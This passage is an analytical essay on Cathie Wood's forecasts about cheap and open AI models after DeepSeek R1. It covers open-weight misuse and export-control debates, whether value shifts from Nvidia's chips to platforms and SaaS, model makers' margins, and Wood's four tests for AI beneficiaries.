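Wood expects AI's most profound benefits to be in health care. In Morningstar's *Cathie Wood*, a February 2026 interview, she predicted that AI would cut the cost of developing a drug from $2.4 billion to $600 million or $700 million within five years. She complained that American regulators were "strangling" health care by focusing too much on safety. She also called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" and ARK "big believers in the open-source movement". She thought China was about six months behind the United States and that the competition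 was making both countries move faster.

In November she made a more detailed case for open models, which JRJ published. She had watched the open-source operating system Linux come to dominate data centers, and she expects open models to have similar strengths: customers can adapt them and control where they run. Open models also widen adoption, hold down the prices of closed ones and help the companies that build applications. The argument doesn't favor all of ARK's holdings, because by then ARK also owned stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which are hurt by this pressure on prices.

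Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a danger in the same openness. In *Import AI 397*, his newsletter of 27 January 2025, he pointed out that DeepSeek had used 800,000 samples, produced with R1's help, to turn other companies' open models into reasoning models. Before R1, anyone who wanted to limit such abilities could try to control chips and electricity, and keep the best models on private servers so that their reasoning didn't leak. Clark wrote that with R1's parameters on the internet, "all these forms of control have become moot". He called the release "a one-way ratchet forward", though he also congratulated DeepSeek on its boldness. Clark worked for a competitor, but his argument doesn't depend on R1 being dangerous, because a later open model might be, and nobody could recall it.

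The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gave an example of the problem in its newsletter on R1. Google had found government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries using its Gemini model and had closed accounts linked to misuse. Nobody can detect misuse and close accounts this way when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. Google found only modest harm, since the hackers mostly used Gemini as a research assistant.

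The center also concluded that any safety strategy must now account for very capable Chinese models. But unlike Clark, it thought control over chips still mattered. A country with more chips can train stronger models and run more copies of them, which is also why Amodei supports export limits.

Wood has partly answered the worry about national control. She thinks the United States will stay ahead and that a close rival helps it do so. She also points out that customers can control where an open model runs, which helps data security only if they use that control. Kharazian inferred from American firms' direct payments to DeepSeek that some were sending data to servers in China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a more cautious case at Airbnb. The company's use of a Chinese model for customer service drew scrutiny from Congress, and its chief executive replied that Chinese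 companies had no access to the data.

Wood has not answered the concern about misuse. The comparison with the early internet suggests that governments can wait for harms to appear and then act, but that is much harder with a model that nobody can withdraw. Her defenders could reply that heavy American regulation would not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing R1, and Clark's own argument supports them. That is a reason to doubt that such regulation would work, but it does not reduce the danger of misuse.

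Cheap AI may also cause harm when people use it as intended. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens, argues that unemployment, stagnant wages and global inequality could outweigh the benefit of lower prices. The tax would begin only once AI was transforming the economy, so that cheap AI could spread first. At the Milken Institute, Wood described workers hurrying to learn the tools because they fear for their jobs. That may well protect the workers who learn fastest, but we can't tell from this how many jobs there will be.

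## Does cheaper AI move value from chips to software?

So far, cheaper AI has not moved value away from chips. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to autumn 2026, and the company kept more than half of it as profit. Wood's forecasts about software look more accurate, since investors turned against subscription software in early 2026 and Palantir has grown quickly. But some of the biggest gains have gone to the companies that make AI models, which don't fit neatly into the layers Wood described.

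### The layers and Wood's claim

People in the industry picture computing as a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below. Chips and data centers are at the bottom. Above them is infrastructure as a service, in which companies such as Amazon rent out computing power. Next comes platform as a service (PaaS), software on which customers build and run their own applications. Software as a service (SaaS), at the top, is finished applications that customers subscribe to.

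Wood's example of a platform is Palantir, whose software combines an organization's data so that staff and AI agents can act on it. Her example of SaaS is Salesforce, whose applications help companies manage their customers.

Wood expected platforms to gain market share, rented infrastructure to hold its share and SaaS to lose some. She told Odd Lots in March 2025 that SaaS was "still growing, but losing share". The invented figures below show how SaaS can grow while losing share.

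| Layer | Revenue before | Share before | Revenue after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented infrastructure | $150 billion | 30% | $300 billion | 30% |
| Platforms | $100 billion | 20% | $350 billion | 35% |
| SaaS | $250 billion | 50% | $350 billion | 35% |
| Total | $500 billion | 100% | $1,000 billion | 100% |

In this example, SaaS revenue grows by 40% but the whole market doubles, so the SaaS share falls from half to about a third. A SaaS company could therefore report record sales every year without proving Wood wrong.

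Wood expected the largest applications to be outside office software. She told Odd Lots that robotaxis would bring in $8 trillion to $10 trillion a year worldwide within five to ten years, up from nothing. She thought Tesla's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, would be 70% to 90% on its robotaxi network, compared with the mid-teens on its cars. In health care, she expected returns on research spending to rise from about 4% to 30% or 40%.

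Neither forecast depends much on DeepSeek. A robotaxi company also has to pay for cars and get permission to run them, and a cheaper language model helps little with either. On the Milken Institute panel in May 2026, Evans was scathing about self-driving forecasts: "We've had autonomy next year for 15 years." Wood said there that investors had shown no interest in companies that combine AI with biology. ARK had been buying them for about four years, but the group had been "dead as a doornail". She blamed research departments that study health care and technology separately.

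### ARK's earlier bet on software

ARK had favored software over chips long before R1, so DeepSeek gave Wood a new argument for a view she already held. In 2023, ARK Invest's *NVIDIA’s First-Quarter Report Blew Away Expectations* estimated that within five to ten years, software would bring in $8 of revenue for every dollar of demand for AI hardware. By August 2024, the estimate was $8 to $20, according to *Is AI Software the Next Big Investment Opportunity?* (Bhushan, 2024), by the managing director of ARK's European business.

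Wood changed which kind of software she favored. In 2023, she said "SaaS providers will generate 8 dollars in revenue" for every dollar of Nvidia hardware, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Cathie Wood says software stocks are next AI bet after Nvidia*. Her picks then were UiPath, which automates office tasks, Twilio, which sells messaging tools to developers, and the online health company Teladoc. By 2025, she had moved SaaS from her expected winners to her expected losers. Changing a forecast when the technology changes is reasonable, but this change makes her record on software less consistent than her record on costs.

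The estimate of $8 in software revenue per dollar of hardware is for a date still years away, and Nvidia's growth keeps making it harder to reach. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data center products a year, so software would have to bring in about $3.4 trillion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion in April 2026, less than 1% of that. The comparison is a little unfair because a chip bought once can support software sales for several years, but most of the predicted software revenue has still not appeared.

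ARK's preference for software was also costly. Its flagship fund cut its Nvidia holding in January 2023 and missed the rally that briefly took the company past $1 trillion in market value that year. Wood later warned investors that Nvidia's growth would slow as supply caught up with demand and big customers designed their own chips. Sherwood News' *Cathie Wood warns investors against buying Nvidia* called the argument fair but said it sounded like a justification for missing Nvidia's rise.

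### Have chips lost value?

In January 2025, Wood expected most new demand for GPUs to come from inference, where Nvidia has stronger competitors than in training. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that work closely together, and Nvidia sells both the chips and the networking equipment that connects them. A finished model can run on far fewer chips, so buyers have more choice.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a different account in February 2025 when he responded to investors who had sold the company's shares. *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025) reports an interview in which he said they had imagined that AI consisted of pre-training followed by inference, and "that paradigm is wrong". They had left out post-training, in which developers refine a model and teach it to reason. Huang said this also needs a huge amount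 of computing power.

R1 is weak evidence for Huang's point, because turning V3 into R1 took only about 5% as many GPU hours as training V3. But Huang was talking about where the industry was going, and demand for Nvidia's chips has since grown a lot. In November 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That is a profit margin of about 56%. If competition in inference had become fierce, Nvidia would probably have had to cut prices and accept a lower margin.

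Share prices were a much less steady guide to DeepSeek's effect in the first weeks. Nolan reported that Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses by 21 February 2025, but they were down almost 20% for the year when Odd Lots released its interview with Wood on 11 March.

Wood can still be right that Nvidia will lose market share, but its sales could grow anyway. ARK Invest forecast in 2026 that custom chips, which large buyers such as Google design for their own use, will take more than a third of the computing market by 2030. It also expects data center spending to grow 2.8-fold over the same period. If, for illustration, Nvidia's share of the chip market fell from 85% today to 50% while the market grew at ARK's rate, its sales would rise by about 65%. They would shrink only if its share fell below about 30%.

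Other hardware companies are growing too. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, beat expectations in autumn 2026 as its growth and order backlog accelerated, according to *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). On the Milken Institute panel, Wood cited a forecast by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, that AI agents could move data centers from about one CPU, or general-purpose processor, for every four GPUs to one for every GPU. Wood also named Intel, Dell and Cisco among the companies involved in the construction boom, which she called "all hands on deck". Growth at other hardware companies fits her view that Nvidia will face more competition, but it also means that more of the money is going to hardware companies.

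By November 2026, investors had become worried about limits on new infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom* (2026) reported Wood's view that these limits could make companies spend with more discipline and leave the industry stronger. That could help software companies that use computing power sparingly. But a shortage also lets the owners of existing chips and data centers charge more, so in the short run value may well stay with them rather than move to software.

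### Have platforms gained and subscriptions lost?

In March 2025, Wood cited the continued slowdown in Salesforce's revenue growth as evidence against SaaS. She expected growth to drop from 9% to 7% in the next quarter, and said that this was "not what's supposed to happen" if AI was helping the company. A company growing at 7% a year loses share in almost any market that AI is expanding.

But large companies often grow more slowly as they run out of new customers, and Salesforce's growth was slowing before R1 came out. We also can't judge a whole layer from one company. The figures fit Wood's forecast, but we can't tell from them whether AI caused the slowdown.

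Stronger support came in early 2026, when investors sold software shares in what the market called the "SaaSpocalypse". At the Milken Institute, Mallaby explained the theory that the companies building the big models would produce AI so good that nobody would need ordinary business software. ARK shares some of this pessimism and still expects a "SaaS-pocalypse" in traditional software, according to iProUP's *Cathie Wood identifica ganadores y perdedores en la carrera por la IA* (2026), which reported on Wood's podcast in November. That sounds much worse than the slow loss of share she described in 2025, when SaaS was still growing.

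A selloff shows only what investors fear. Deloitte's *Software industry outlook* found that younger AI companies are gaining share where customers want agility and are also creating new markets, but that work requiring high reliability and close integration still depends heavily on established suppliers. Deloitte expected those suppliers to become platforms for building and running AI agents, and to buy companies that could help. Rike and Buchanan reported that Salesforce bought Cresta and Rune in November 2026 to expand in customer support and defense.

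If SaaS companies become platforms, Wood's forecast gets harder to test. Salesforce, for example, could keep its customers and sell them agents instead of subscriptions. Statisticians would then record the shift from SaaS to platforms that Wood predicted, even though the same company would still be earning the revenue.

Palantir's results for the autumn of 2026 were very strong and its sales to businesses grew, though Rike and Buchanan noted that analysts saw some warning signs. Palantir's leaders argue that AI agents need its "Ontology", a structured description of a customer's data and operations, to do anything useful. New Constructs' *The price is not right for Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes them alongside Oracle's Larry Ellison, who said in December 2025 that the leading models "are all basically the same". Ellison thought the only lasting advantage was secure access to a company's private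 data. These executives would be expected to say this because they sell software that manages such data, but their argument is close to Wood's.

The best evidence on rented infrastructure is the shortage of capacity. Evans told the Milken Institute panel that customers could probably fill twice as many data centers even if the models stopped improving. That is consistent with Wood's forecast that infrastructure would hold its share, though she may have been too cautious. iProUP reported that by November 2026 ARK was betting on a new kind of infrastructure, SpaceX's planned computing in orbit.

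The companies that build models are harder to classify. Developers who rent a model to build their own products use it as a platform, but someone who pays a monthly fee for ChatGPT is buying SaaS. Wood's forecast looks very good if we count the revenue of model makers like Anthropic as platform revenue, but if we count only companies like Palantir, she missed some of the fastest growth in the industry.

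### Could the model makers end up like telecom companies?

Benedict Evans agrees with Wood that value will move up the stack, but he doubts that the model makers will keep much of it. He told the Milken Institute panel that when he began his career as a telecom analyst around 2000, investors expected fast mobile internet to change the world. It did, but the network operators gained very little. They spent 15% to 20% of revenue on equipment every year, and their customers' data use grew many thousands of times, but most of their shares were still below their 2000 level 25 years later. The profits went to companies that built services on top of the networks.

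Evans expects three to six companies to spend between $250 billion and $2 trillion a year on models. He thinks they will have enough revenue to pay for this but no profit margin. He sees no network effect in AI like the one Windows had, since an application can switch from one model to another. Developers wrote programs for Windows because everyone used it, and people used it because it had the programs. Some of the AI competitors also have very profitable businesses elsewhere and can afford to sell AI at cost.

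Wood, whose firm had stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, replied by citing Anthropic's revenue growth and mentioned rumors that its annualized revenue had since reached $44 billion. But Evans had already assumed that the model makers would have plenty of revenue, so to answer him, Wood would have needed to show that they can keep some of it as profit. She also conceded that developers are "not loyal" and go wherever performance is best, which is close to Evans's argument.

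Wood's better answer is her forecast that few competitors will survive. In September 2025 she said the field had already narrowed to four main companies and might shrink to two (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Cathie Wood says the AI race has already shrunk*). Two companies could charge higher prices than six could. By November 2026 she saw OpenAI and Anthropic in front, with Google's Gemini behind. However, having few sellers doesn't guarantee high profits. Many countries have only three or four mobile networks, and the telecom companies Evans discusses still struggled.

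The evidence since May is mixed. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that a price war might hurt the model makers' margins even as it increased demand. In November, documents for Anthropic's stock market listing showed massive growth but also enormous commitments to pay for computing power. Rike and Buchanan reported that its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. Investors evidently expected profits, as the earlier telecom investors had.

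Sebastian Mallaby also doubted that the model makers could keep prices up, since he counted five competing labs in the West and perhaps four or five in China. He made an exception for coding, where Anthropic had a clearly useful product. Unlike Wood, he thought some SaaS companies "could be in great shape". Large companies already trust their software suppliers and have built their work around the suppliers' software, so the easiest way for them to adopt AI may be to ask a supplier to add a model such as Claude to that software.

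In that case the supplier keeps the customer and can switch to a cheaper model whenever one appears. DeepSeek would then have helped the SaaS companies that Wood expected to lose share. Microsoft may be an early example. Rike and Buchanan reported in November that its assistant, Copilot, was beginning to block Claude among business customers. But Mallaby offered his theory as a possibility and said nobody yet knows who will capture the value.

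Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, warned in July 2026 that cheap Chinese models could destroy capital in the American market. If customers can get nearly the same work from a much cheaper model, American companies may have to cut prices before they recover what they spent on training and data centers, and their investors could lose money. By August, *China’s Open Weight Challenge and the Future of AI Economics* (2026), a podcast from the investment bank William Blair, described the effect of these models on model makers, hyperscalers and software companies as one of the bigger debates in AI.

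Christopher Wood's warning and Cathie Wood's forecast that value will move toward applications could both come true if application companies gain from low prices while the owners of models and data centers lose money. That would be awkward for ARK, which owns both kinds of company. Competition could also drive down prices in every layer. The people who use AI would then get most of the benefit, and investors might get little.

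### Wood's four tests

In November 2026, Cathie Wood named four traits to look for in companies that will benefit from AI: proprietary data, customer relationships, control of the workflow and pricing power. ARK was already looking for proprietary data and good distribution in 2023, and Wood told Odd Lots in 2025 that proprietary data was perhaps the most important advantage.

The tests don't clearly favor platforms over SaaS. Salesforce has long relationships with its customers, and their sales staff work in its software all day. Palantir's software is also part of its customers' daily work, but much of the data belongs to the customers, who could in principle take it elsewhere. Tesla collects its own driving data, so it fits the first test better. Anthropic has a strong position in coding, but Wood's remark about disloyal developers suggests its customer relationships are weak.

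Pricing power differs from the other three because it mostly results from having some other advantage. It is also the easiest to check, since a company with it can keep its profit margin when competitors cut prices. Nvidia, which ARK moved away from, still passes that test easily.
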